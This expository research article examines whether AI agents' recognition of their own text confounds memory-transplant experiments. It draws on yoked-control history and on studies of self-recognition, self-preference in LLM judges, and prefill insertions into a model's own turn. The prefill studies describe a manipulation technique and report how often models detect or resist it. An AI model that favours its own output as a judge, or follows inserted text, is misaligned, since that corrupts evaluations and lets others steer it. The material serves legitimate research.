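# Recognition of self-written text as a confound in memory transplants between AI agents

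## What a memory transplant is and what it is meant to show

In a memory transplant, a researcher gives the stored memories of one AI agent (the donor) to another (the recipient) and observes what the recipient does. Agents that work over days or weeks keep written notes about what they did and read them before acting again. If an agent's behaviour drifts over that time, the cause could be the content of the notes or the fact that the agent made the choices they describe. A transplant seems to separate these two causes cleanly, because the recipient reads the same notes but made none of the choices.

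A memory transplant can be confounded because the transplanted notes carry their author's wording, habits and preferences, and the recipient may respond to them differently for that reason alone. Few experiments have tested this directly.

### An agent and its memory

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine which token is likely to come next. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use, so a conversation on Monday does not change the model that handles a conversation on Tuesday. Engineers call such a model stateless. An agent is a model plus software that supplies its inputs and carries out the actions its outputs specify. To give an agent a memory, the software has to store records of past events outside the model.

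OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, has the usual parts. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a site about the framework by the research group Bau Lab, lists a file for the agent's personality and values, a file for what it should remember long term, and a folder of daily logs. The personality file is a persona prompt, the fixed instruction that defines who the agent is. The other files make up the memory store. When a session starts, the software assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. The context includes the persona prompt, stored notes, the user's message, and later whatever the tools return. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that beyond this "there is no hidden state."

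Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the cycle as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, and the function $R$ reads whatever seems relevant from the memory $M_t$. The model $\pi_\theta$ combines these with its current goals $g_t$ and produces an action $a_t$. The function $U$ then updates the memory using the action, the feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. Du stresses that $U$ may summarise, merge or delete entries as well as append them. The weights $\theta$ have no subscript $t$ because experience changes $M$ but not $\theta$, and this distinction is important for a transplant.

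The two equations also form a loop, because what the agent does shapes what it writes to the store, which in turn shapes what it does next. When the model decides what to save, the persona prompt also affects what the store contains. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, where they simulated a social network of fifty agents and later exchanged some of the agents' memories. They note that the persona that experienced an event also wrote the account of it.

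Suppose an agent arranges shipping for a small firm and has just learned that a courier, North, delivered an urgent parcel on time. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation of a feature for its Claude models, describes how the agent could save this information. The model outputs a request to create a file containing the words "Urgent order: chose North, arrived on time." The model cannot access the disk itself, so the application around it creates the file in storage that the developer controls and returns a line confirming that the file exists. The session then ends and its context is lost. The next morning, a new context opens with the persona prompt and an instruction, which Anthropic's interface adds automatically, to check the memory directory before doing anything else. The model requests a listing and then the file, and the application returns the note with a line number in front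 of it. The delivery can affect what the agent does in the new session only after this step. If someone had replaced the file overnight, the model would have received the replacement text through the same steps.

Other systems load memory without a request. According to *Persistent Memory*, by its maker Nous Research, Hermes Agent copies its notes into the opening instructions of every session, under a heading that describes them as "your personal notes". The copy doesn't change during a session, so a new note first appears in the next one. Nous Research also warns of a common fault in which a model says it has saved something but never calls the tool to do so, leaving the next session with no record of it.

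### The comparison

The shipping agent, A, handles ten orders, one per session. For each order it picks North, which is expensive and punctual, or South, which is cheap and sometimes late, and writes a line about the choice and the outcome. A picks North eight times. Agent B has shipped nothing. The researcher copies A's file into B's store, then tests A and B on the same eleventh order, which is not very urgent and comes with a discount from South. Agent C, set up like B, takes the test with an empty store.

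Suppose, with invented figures, that A picks North in 90 of 100 repetitions of the test, B in 60 and C in 40. On the natural reading, the 50-point gap between A and C has two parts. The 20 points between B and C come from the content of the history, which B has and C lacks. The other 30 points come from having made the choices, since A made them and B only read about them. Perhaps A has something like a commitment to North, similar to what psychologists describe in people who stick with a decision because they made it.

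For a language model the second half of this reading is in difficulty from the start. A fixed-weight model has no record of writing a note beyond the text in front of it. In a new session A does not recall picking North. It has a file that reports the choice, and so does B. If both agents run on the same model with the same persona prompt, and the same file sits in the same place, their contexts are identical to the letter, and the model gives the same probabilities to every possible continuation. Any gap between them is then sampling noise. (Within one session the software may keep intermediate computations from earlier turns, but those follow from the same text.)

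So a gap of 30 points must come from some difference between A and B. A's context may still hold material that the file leaves out, such as the reasoning before each choice. Or B may run on a different model or under a different persona prompt, such as one that favors thrift. B's own leanings can then lower its score, which is why C has to share B's setup. But a change of model or persona also makes A's notes foreign to B. B would have phrased them differently and set different priorities, and it might give them less weight for that reason. The researcher would see a lower score for B and could easily attribute it to B never having made the choices itself.

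### The yoked design

Animal psychologists have used this kind of comparison, called a yoked design, since the 1960s. One subject controls an event, and its partner receives the same event at the same moments but cannot control it. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) recounts the version that Seligman and Maier introduced. One group of dogs could end each electric shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with a dog in the first, and its shocks started and stopped with its partner's regardless of what it did. A third group received no shocks and served as a baseline. Since the shocks were physically identical within each pair, any later difference between partners had to come from control.

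Agent A corresponds to the dog with the panel, B to its yoked partner and C to the dog that received no shocks. The dogs without control later failed to learn an easy escape that the others learned well, and Seligman and Maier concluded that the failing dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. Baratta and colleagues now hold the reverse, on neural evidence: prolonged shock produces the passivity by itself, and the experience of control prevents it. The original experiments showed that control made a difference, but not which dog in the pair had acquired something. The 30-point difference between A and B is ambiguous in the same way. Choosing may have added something to A, or a stranger's file may have influenced B less than a file of its own would have.

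A transplant replays a finished history, whereas the dogs in each pair received their shocks together. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* also used replay. One group of rats, which could avoid a shock by stepping onto a platform, trained a day ahead of their partners. The experimenters scored by hand how much of each shock every rat in this group received, then gave its partner a roughly matching schedule. The partners had no platform in their boxes, so the two groups differed slightly in their surroundings as well as in control. Similarly, a donor and a recipient with different persona prompts differ in more than control.

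*mini-psych-agent* (2026) applies the arrangement to language-model agents. In one condition, the agent's choices decide what happens next. In the other, the replay condition, the task follows a fixed path that the researchers sampled from a model of human choices, and the software records these forced actions in the agent's memory. The software scores the agent's own proposals but does not carry them out, so the agent's memory may contain actions that differ from the ones it proposed.

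The parallel with animals fails at one important point. A yoked dog gets the shock itself, and nothing about a shock identifies the animal that ended it. A recipient agent gets somebody's account of an event, and the account may identify who wrote it.

### What makes a memory an agent's own

"Its own memory" can mean text that the same model wrote under the same persona prompt. This is ownership by origin, and it can be described with two terms from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a system picks its outputs. On-policy text is text the model produced under its present setup. Off-policy text comes from any other source, such as a person, another model, or the same model with another persona. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) uses the terms mainly to contrast a model's own responses with those of other models, and it examines a single model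 under two personas as a separate case. The two-persona case is the relevant one whenever donor and recipient share their weights, as in the simulation by Alisch and colleagues.

A memory can also be an agent's own in that it fits how the agent usually acts. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) separated fit from origin in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, reworded each question seven times, and kept only the questions on which a model's answer never changed. They then inserted text into the model's side of the conversation, arguing either for the usual answer or against it. All of the inserted text was off-policy, but only the half that argued against the usual answer was out of character.

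Memory also carries a label, such as the heading in Hermes Agent that presents all the text below it as the agent's personal notes, whoever wrote it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes work in which researchers gave search agents a history of fruitless steps. In one comparison, they varied only the label, describing identical work as either the agent's own or someone else's while keeping the transcript format constant.

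A text's position in a conversation can mark it as the model's own, as a label would. Chat models receive conversations as marked user and model turns, and a prefill is text that someone else places in the model's turn, as if the model had written it. Developers do this for innocent reasons. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends writing the first words of an answer for the model to continue, to fix a format or hold a role. Wang and colleagues count three forms of prefill: a stretch of reasoning that breaks off mid-sentence, the first 25 or so words of an answer, and a complete earlier turn. Not every model accepts all three. According to a changelog from the software maker Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and later models reject a conversation that ends on a prefilled turn, and the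 remedy is to add a user message at the end.

Notes from a memory store usually reach the model through its system prompt or a tool result, so they may carry the agent's name without appearing in its own turns, as a prefill does. If a researcher transplants the conversation history along with the notes, the donor's words do appear in the recipient's turns. Results about prefills therefore apply fairly directly to transplants that include the history, but only by inference to transplants of notes alone.

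Origin, fit and label can combine in almost any way:

| Text in the agent's context | Same model and persona wrote it | Fits how the agent usually acts | Labelled or placed as its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's note from its last session | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A donor's notes under "your personal notes" | Not if model or persona differs | Depends on the donor | Yes |
| An inserted answer arguing for the agent's usual preference | No | Yes | Yes |
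| The agent's past work, described as a colleague's | Yes | Usually | No |

Such mixtures also arise outside experiments. Hermes Agent can have a cheaper model review a conversation and save notes, which then appear under the same personal heading. Nous Research advises against running two agents on one store, because they build up a state that neither wrote alone. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, by contrast, describes stores that several agents share by design. OpenClaw lets users import notes from Codex, Claude Code and Hermes, which amounts to a memory transplant. It files the notes in a folder named after their source, so the label stays accurate.

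The researcher who copied A's file into B's store kept the label. If B had a different model or persona, the copying also changed the origin and probably the fit. B's later behaviour depended on both the content of the history and B's response to text it had not written, and B's score of 60 does not separate the two. The size of the second effect depends on self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own text from others' text, whether shown in an explicit answer or only in changed behaviour. The question is whether language models recognise their own text well enough, and act on that recognition strongly enough, to produce a gap between donor and recipient that a researcher would mistake for an effect of having chosen.

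## How recognising foreign text can bias the comparison

A little notation helps to show where recognition enters a transplant. Write an agent's measured behaviour as

$$Y = f(a, m, o)$$

where $a$ is the agent that reads the memory (its weights and persona prompt together), $m$ is the content of the memory, and $o$ is how far the agent treats the record as its own. At $o = 0$ the agent reads the record as a stranger's. At $o = 1$ it acts on the record as a report of its own past conduct.

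The researcher suspects that the function needs a further variable, $c$, equal to 1 for an agent that made the choices in the record and 0 for an agent that only reads about them. The quantity of interest is the change in behaviour when $c$ changes and everything else stays put. For a donor $D$ that is

$$f(D, m, o_D, 1) - f(D, m, o_D, 0).$$

A transplant cannot deliver this number directly, because nobody can run the donor again with its choices unmade. It delivers the difference between the donor and some recipient $R$:

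$$f(D, m, o_D, 1) - f(R, m, o_R, 0).$$

Here the reader of the memory has changed as well, and so has the degree of ownership. Adding and subtracting two intermediate cases splits the result into parts:

$$\underbrace{f(D,m,o_D,1)-f(D,m,o_D,0)}_{\text{choosing}}+\underbrace{f(D,m,o_D,0)-f(D,m,o_R,0)}_{\text{ownership}}+\underbrace{f(D,m,o_R,0)-f(R,m,o_R,0)}_{\text{agent}}$$

The researcher wants the choosing part and gets the sum. The ownership part is the bias that recognition causes. The agent part covers every other reason why the recipient responds differently to the same content, such as a thrifty persona that reports of punctual deliveries hardly move. (Where the factors interact, changing them in another order gives parts of different sizes, though the sum stays the same.)

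Researchers can remove some of the difference due to the agents themselves by also testing each agent with an empty store and comparing changes from that baseline instead of raw scores. This does not remove the effect of ownership, because an agent with an empty store has no foreign text to react to.

### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, the shipping agents answer a questionnaire that scores them from 0 (only price matters) to 1 (only punctuality matters). With empty memory stores, donor and recipient both score 0.30. With the donor's notes about North in context, the donor scores 0.80 and the recipient 0.60. The same history is therefore associated with a shift of 0.50 in the donor's values and 0.30 in the recipient's.

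If the recipient gives foreign text the same weight as its own, its shift of 0.30 is the effect of the history, and the remaining 0.20 of the donor's 0.50 is the effect of having chosen. But if the recipient discounts foreign text by 40%, a history that would shift it by 0.50 at full weight shifts it by only 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, which matches the observed shift. The history would then account for the donor's entire 0.50, leaving no effect of having chosen.

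The experiment simply supplies too few equations. Let $h$ be the shift that the history produces at full weight, $w_D$ and $w_R$ the weights that donor and recipient give it, and $k$ the contribution of having chosen. Then

$$w_D h + k = 0.50 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_R h = 0.30.$$

Eliminating $h$ gives

$$k = 0.50 - 0.30 \times \frac{w_D}{w_R},$$

so the answer turns on the ratio of the two weights, and a plain transplant does not measure that ratio. If the donor reads at full weight, the same data support any of these conclusions:

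| Recipient's discount on foreign text | Shift due to the history | Shift due to having chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.60 | −0.10 |

In the last row, having chosen would have weakened the donor's shift.

The error can also arise in the donor's arm. The recipient may give the notes ordinary weight while the donor gives its own record two thirds more. This would raise 0.30 to 0.50, again leaving none of the difference to attribute to choosing. The result is the same if the recipient underweights the notes by a fifth and the donor overweights its record by a third. The data cannot distinguish these cases, but the researcher should report the strength of the history as 0.50 if only the recipient discounts and 0.30 if only the donor inflates. A model that judges its own past acts leniently would add to the inflation.

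There is some evidence for such a premium. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, and then asked again. The second prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx", and most versions added invented advice attributed to a second model. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed it.

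That comparison alone doesn't establish that the model favours an answer for being its own. Hiding the answer also removes its content, and perhaps any visible answer would have acted as an anchor. More importantly, the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Kumaran and colleagues call the effect "choice-supportive bias", a term from psychology, but in the terms above it belongs to $o$, not $c$, because the model had made its choice in both conditions and the effect depended on what the prompt showed and to whom it attributed the answer. One-letter answers within a single conversation also differ greatly from a file of notes, so the result supports the direction of the inflation but doesn't show its size.

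### Why authorship alone cannot matter

A sceptic can reply that the ownership part should not exist, since a model with fixed weights responds only to the text in front of it. The probability of each next token depends on the weights $\theta$ and the context $x$ alone:

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \theta, x).$$

This function does not take the author of the text in $x$ as an input, and $o$ depends on the same two inputs. Two agents that share both inputs therefore have the same $o$ and the same output probabilities.

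Real systems come close to this ideal but don't always meet it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with settings that always select the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The answers differed because computers round numbers when adding them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order changed with the number of requests the server was processing together. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

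Rounding can make an agent that has just written a passage differ from an agent that reads it. Software often processes incoming text in large blocks but generates text one token at a time, and the two procedures may add the same numbers in different orders. Within a session, the resulting rounding differences are the only effect of authorship beyond the text itself. There is no reason to expect them to favour North or South, so they should average out over repeated trials, and they do not outlast the session.

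The sceptic's argument applies to more than ownership, though, since $c$ is not an input to the model's function either. A clean transplant between identical agents therefore can't reveal an effect of having chosen, because the design rules one out in advance. It can still test the experimental setup, since a reliable gap would mean that the two contexts differed in some way.

So recognition can bias a transplant only where donor and recipient differ in weights, persona, the wording of the record or the surrounding context. All of these differences occur in practice. Weights differ whenever a firm replaces one model with another and keeps the notes. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) describes this as a split between the model that wrote the notes and the model that now reads them. Wording changes when a researcher tidies a donor's file, replaces a name, or turns "I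 chose North" into "the agent chose North".

A difference in persona can affect how a model reads text even when the weights are the same. Asvin G. and Lindsey had one Llama model write text under each of eight personas and then read it under each of the eight. They measured entropy, or how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy was lowest when the reading persona matched the writing persona.

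Asvin G. and Lindsey also showed that surrounding context matters. They took the opening words of the model's answer to a request to describe haggis and placed them at the start of its answer to a vaguer request, to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Entropy rose in the same way for all eight topics they tried. The same model had written those words, so they were foreign only to their new context. A donor's notes can therefore become foreign text in a transplant without leaving the donor's own model. The experiment measured how widely the model spread its predictions, not how much weight it gave to a record of past conduct, so it is an inference that higher entropy leads the model to discount such a record.

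### Agents whose weights change

The argument so far holds only if the weights stay fixed. They do in the Claude Opus 5.5 agent of *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) and in most other agents with written memory. But *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that developers can also put information into the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. A donor trained this way has part of its past stored in its weights, outside any file that a researcher could copy.

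Older work on game-playing agents shows that choosing actions can matter a great deal when agents learn by updating their weights. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) used a yoked design for Atari games. An active agent played and learned from its play, while a passive agent with the same architecture trained on the same data in the same order but did not control the game. The active agents learned to play, but the passive ones generally failed. After 100 million steps, the two disagreed about the best action in more than three quarters of situations, averaged over 57 games.

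In that version the networks began with different random weights, so Ostrovski and colleagues also copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on the original's play. The copy played near-optimally at first, but its performance declined rapidly in all but the easiest games. They argue that a network's estimates can be far off for actions that rarely appear in its data. An agent in control can correct an overestimate by trying the action and seeing the poor result, but a passive agent can't.

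Choosing has a real effect here, but the effect consists of corrected errors, not anything like commitment. Weight updates don't produce it automatically, because two identical agents that received identical updates would stay identical, for the same reason that identical contexts give identical outputs. The effect could arise when the updates differ, for example when a donor trains on its own sessions and the recipient only reads about them. These agents were small networks that estimated the value of moves in a game, so the size of the effect in a language model is unknown.

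### Confound or route

*Sources of Extraneous Variability* (2013), a textbook chapter on psychological experiments, describes confounding variables as those that affect the scores in one group differently from the scores in another. They may make the researcher see an effect that does not exist if they shift scores in the expected direction, or hide a real effect if they shift scores the other way. Recognition is a confound when it lowers the recipient's score. The researcher expected a lower score from an agent that had not chosen, so the drop could be mistaken for the expected effect. A recipient that gave foreign notes extra weight, perhaps because it took them for instructions, would bias the comparison the other way, which may hide a real effect.

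But a variable that differs between the groups can also be a mediator, meaning that the cause works through it. Suppose the shipping agent chooses North, writes a note in its own style, and sticks with North the next day because it reads the note as a report of its own conduct. Recognition is then part of how the past choice affects the present one, and a researcher who removed it would remove part of the effect under study. This matters even more for an agent with fixed weights, because its past choices can affect its later behaviour only through text. Once the content of that text is accounted for, the remaining effect comes from how the agent responds to its form, including signs of who wrote it.

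Whether recognition is a confound or a finding depends on the question. It is a confound if we want to know whether making a choice leaves an agent with something no record could convey (for fixed weights, the answer is already no). But the extra weight agents give to notes that look like their own may be a large part of why they persist in their habits over weeks. A firm that gives an old memory store to a new model doesn't need this distinction, since it only has to know how the new model will behave.

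Even if an agent sticks with a choice because it recognises its own notes, that isn't evidence that making the choice was necessary for the commitment. The agent would respond to a perfect forgery of its notes exactly as it responds to the originals, because the text is the same. It could then show "commitment" to a courier it had never used. A study that found this effect would show that agents stick to what they take to be their own record, but not that making a choice commits an agent to it.

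In a transplant between unlike agents, recognition also has causes unrelated to the donor's choices. The recipient may find the notes foreign because the donor's persona was chatty, or because another company trained the donor's model. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* makes the general point that self-attribution depends on how a model uses its memory, and so on both its weights and the software around it. The part of $o_D - o_R$ that comes from such mismatches is a confound on any interpretation, and only the part that comes from marks left by the choices can count as a route.

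The content of the memory has the same problem, because the donor's persona also influenced what went into the file. Alisch and colleagues suggest that an anxious agent would probably be more likely to note being ignored than an agent that cared only about its tasks. Copying the file holds $m$ constant, but a recipient that had lived through the same events would have written a different file.

### Church's criticism of yoked controls

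Psychologists faced a related problem in yoked experiments. In 1964 Russell Church argued that ordinary differences between individuals can produce a systematic gap in such an experiment even when having control has no effect. This is surprising because random assignment is supposed to turn such differences into random noise.

*Learned helplessness in chickens* (Job, 1987) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose half of the animals are sensitive to shock and half are insensitive. A sensitive animal that can end the shock does so quickly, so it and its yoked partner receive short shocks. An insensitive animal lets the shock run on. Sensitive animals in control therefore never receive long shocks, but sensitive yoked animals do when their partners are insensitive, which happens in a quarter of all pairs. If long shocks harm only sensitive animals, a quarter of the yoked group will do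 badly later and none of the controlling group will. The two groups contain the same mixture of animals but differ in how well the shocks suit the animals that receive them.

The argument has a compact general form, though the notation is not Church's. Let harm be the product of an animal's sensitivity $s$ and the duration $d$ of its shocks. Yoked animals receive durations unrelated to their own sensitivity, so the expected gap between the groups is

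$$E[s]\,E[d] - E[s\,d] = -\operatorname{Cov}(s, d).$$

Since sensitive animals produce shorter shocks, the covariance is negative and the gap is positive. More animals will not shrink it.

Church described a second source of bias, which is that an animal's sensitivity to shock varies from moment to moment. The animal in control can end a shock quickly when it is most sensitive, but its partner cannot. Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, traces this bias to the fact that only the controlling animal's response stops the shock, and it does so for both animals. Headless cockroaches had seemed to learn to hold a leg out of salt water to avoid shocks, and to remember this later. Willner also found a fault in the evidence for memory. The leg sank back slowly after training, so the trained animals began the second test from an easier position, which was enough to explain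 their advantage. Transplants can go wrong in a similar way when a researcher tests a donor with part of its old conversation still in context.

Cormier (1974), in *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, tested Church's argument in three experiments with 228 rabbits. Cormier matched animals before pairing them, gave controlling animals several partners, swapped the roles within pairs, and yoked animals to themselves. The results supported Church, and Cormier concluded that the design had produced the difference between rabbits that could avoid the shock and rabbits that could not.

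The dispute then extended to learned helplessness, the passivity that Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, attributed to shocks the animal could not control. In 1978 Costello proposed that Church's bias might account for it. Job replied with an experiment in which each chick that could control the shocks had two yoked partners. Both partners received the same pattern of shocks, so if the pattern did the damage, their later scores should have been correlated. Job found no correlation, but with only nine such pairs, the experiment could have missed even a strong one. Job's other result is more convincing. Of the 18 yoked chicks, 16 showed the effect, whereas Church's argument predicts a quarter of them and a generous extension of it predicts half.

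Job added that this answered Costello but not Church, and that the bias from momentary variation remained untested. Church's chapter *The yoked control design* (1989) reviews the replies and concludes that no modification can repair the design as a test of control.

How much of this applies to agents depends on what the donor and recipient share. Suppose, with invented figures again, that half of a population of agents have thrifty personas and half have punctual ones. Each donor builds up a history that suits its own persona. A history that suits its reader raises the choice of the recorded courier by 20 points over the empty-store baseline, and one that doesn't raises it by 10. Donors always read suitable histories, so they shift by 20 points. Recipients drawn at random read suitable histories half of the time, so they shift by 15 on average. Having made the earlier choices does not cause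 this 5-point gap, and randomly assigning agents to the two roles doesn't remove it. If both kinds of history raised the choice equally, subtracting the baselines would remove the gap. Church's bias therefore arises only when a history's effect depends on how well it suits the reader.

Education researchers who use yoked designs have a partial answer to this problem. In *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, one learner gets help adapted to their needs and a partner gets the same help regardless of theirs. The study separates the times when the help suited the partner from the times when it did not. A researcher whose agents differ could similarly record how well each history fits its recipient.

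Church's argument from stable differences does not apply between agents with the same weights and persona prompt, because they have no individual differences. The argument from momentary variation barely applies when the recipient is given a finished file, since it makes no responses while the history unfolds. It applies better to the replay condition of *mini-psych-agent*, where the software overrides an agent's proposals step by step.

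The criticism also applies to agents that differ from each other, and the problem is harder to isolate than it was in animals. A history that fits an agent badly may look like another agent's history because of the poor fit, whereas a shock that suits a dog badly does not look like another dog's shock. Poor fit can therefore weaken a history's effect directly and also make the recipient treat it less as its own.

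## Whether models can tell their own text from another's when asked

The simplest way to test self-recognition is to show a model a text and ask whether it wrote it. Most researchers have done this by pasting the text, such as a summary or some code, into a question. Others insert the text into the model's own side of a conversation and ask afterwards. Transplanted notes fall somewhere between the two, since the agent usually receives them as material to read, but with a label that presents them as its own.

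### Loose text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) started much of this work with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had models write summaries and then tested whether the models could recognise them. In the pairwise test, a model saw its own summary next to another author's and had to pick the one it wrote. In the individual test, it saw one summary and answered yes or no. GPT-4 reached 73.5% without special training, as Barkhordar and Thapa report in *Style, Not Self* (2026), but all the other untrained models were near chance on single texts. Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries better. As recognition improved, the models showed more self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own text above comparable text by others. A recipient that recognised a donor's notes as foreign might therefore give them less weight.

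Davidson and colleagues (2024), by contrast, tested ten models in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* and found no consistent ability to recognise their own answers. The models tended to pick the answer they judged best, whoever had written it. A strong model paired with a weak one will therefore seem to recognise itself, because its answer is usually better.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, gave ten models 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500, with each model having written a tenth of them. Asked whether they had written each text, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always saying no. Most of them rarely claimed authorship, though GLM 4.5 claimed nearly half of the texts. When the models had to name the author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10–11%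 of the time, against 10% for guessing, and at most five of them ever named themselves. At least 94% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. In one chain of reasoning, GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a candidate on the grounds that it had not been released yet. A question about authorship therefore also tests what a model has learned about itself by name, which may be out of date.

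In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. Typical accuracy was higher when models compared two texts than when they judged one, and higher when the text was pasted into the user's message than when it appeared as the model's own earlier turn. Accuracy also depended on how strong the model was relative to the other model, as measured by a public leaderboard on which people vote between answers. Models were nearly perfect against much weaker models but fell below chance against stronger ones, whose text they claimed as their own.

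St. Amand and colleagues then asked models which text was better instead of which they had written. In the pairwise tests, how often models picked their own text as better accounted for 61–89% of the variance in how often they recognised it. This supports Davidson and colleagues, but quality does not fully explain recognition. At equal strength, estimated accuracy in pairwise tests with pasted text was still above chance for 21 of 23 model set-ups. Results were weakest when a single text was shown as the model's own earlier turn, which is the arrangement closest to a transplanted conversation history. Every estimate there was within five points of chance.

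Models judging code rely on surface cues in much the same way. Barkhordar and Thapa had five models solve programming problems, then asked each model whether it had written a given solution. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on its own solutions and its accuracy on solutions it didn't write. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Scores ranged from 49% to 58%, and GPT-5 never claimed authorship in 1,668 trials.

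In the pairwise version, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was longer. Most models claimed the longer, better documented solution as their own. GPT-5 scored 81.9% against Grok 4 Fast, but only 45.2% after Barkhordar and Thapa removed the comments and type annotations and gave the variables generic names. A simple trained classifier still got 93.9% of those stripped pairs right, so the code still contained marks of its author that GPT-5's answers did not reflect. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, found a similar gap in three small models. The models' internal signals separated their own text from other text, but their answers on single texts averaged below 50% accuracy.

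Models can also compare one part of a text with the rest. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, had one model write a story and another change part of it, then asked the first model which part had changed. Across six models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance, though it varied a lot between pairs of models. Accuracy fell as the stories got longer, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find. A model could make a similar comparison within a memory store that several models write to, but not within one that a transplant has replaced entirely.

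### Preference without recognition

A model could favour its own text without recognising it at all. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that models favour text they find predictable. They measure this with perplexity, which for a text of $N$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid \theta, x_{<i})\right).$$

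A text has low perplexity for a model when the model assigns high probability to each token given the tokens before it. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity because the model drew it from those same probabilities. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity and found that models favoured the lower-perplexity response more strongly than human judges did, whether or not one of the responses was the model's own.

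Later results suggest predictability is at most part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how judges score their own and others' outputs of similar perplexity, using a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges favour their own. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on health questions. Bias also varied with recognition, and the ratio reached 1.88 for coding outputs the judges identified as their own. That last figure is hard to interpret because models tend to claim text they rate highly, so an output's perceived quality could produce both the "recognition" and the favourable score.

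St. Amand and colleagues have better evidence that recognition can cause preference, because they changed recognition by training. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B to claim the text of another model, Qwen 3.0 30B, as its own. When it then ranked answers from many models, it placed Qwen's an average of 1.14 places higher than before. Training that only made it better at telling styles apart would not obviously have favoured Qwen. But the effects were uneven, and one of the three models trained on their own text mostly ranked that text lower afterwards. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) provides separate evidence that predictability alone does not explain the preference, since changing the stated author shifted the scores of identical texts.

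Both accounts predict the same direction of bias in a transplant, but under different conditions. If models favour predictable text, a recipient could underweight a donor's notes without any sign that it had noticed a different author, and asking it who wrote them would not reveal the problem. It would also treat another author's notes like its own if they were phrased as it would phrase them.

### Text inserted into the model's own turns

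Wang and colleagues' study of prefills comes closer to a transplant because the test takes place inside the conversation. They deliberately used trivial preferences, such as a choice between two kinds of game, which give a model little to object to. A model that refuses to continue a speech about taking over the world may be objecting to the content, whoever wrote it. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 of these preference questions, and Wang and colleagues kept the 652 that Claude Opus 4.5 answered consistently enough.

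They then tried each of the three forms of prefill. When the prefill was a complete earlier answer, they added a user message asking for one final choice. They recorded two outcomes, detection and resistance. Detection means that the model answers that some of its text was not its own when asked afterwards whether any was inserted. The standard question explained what a prefill attack is and allowed no reasoning before the answer. Resistance means that the model's final choice differs from the inserted position, whether or not the model reports anything odd.

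With inserted reasoning that argued against its usual preference, Opus 4.5 reached 67.6% balanced accuracy in detection and resisted in 48.6% of cases. It never flagged its own unaltered text. Since one half of the balanced score was therefore perfect, 67.6% means that it flagged about 35% of the insertions. An earlier answer, the case most like a past record, did much less to arouse suspicion:

| Text inserted into Opus 4.5's turn | Flagged when asked | Flagged but followed | Not flagged, not followed |
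|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | about 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of an answer | about 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08 across all models, types of insertion and directions of argument. A model can report an insertion and still go along with it, or reject the inserted position while reporting that all of the text is its own.

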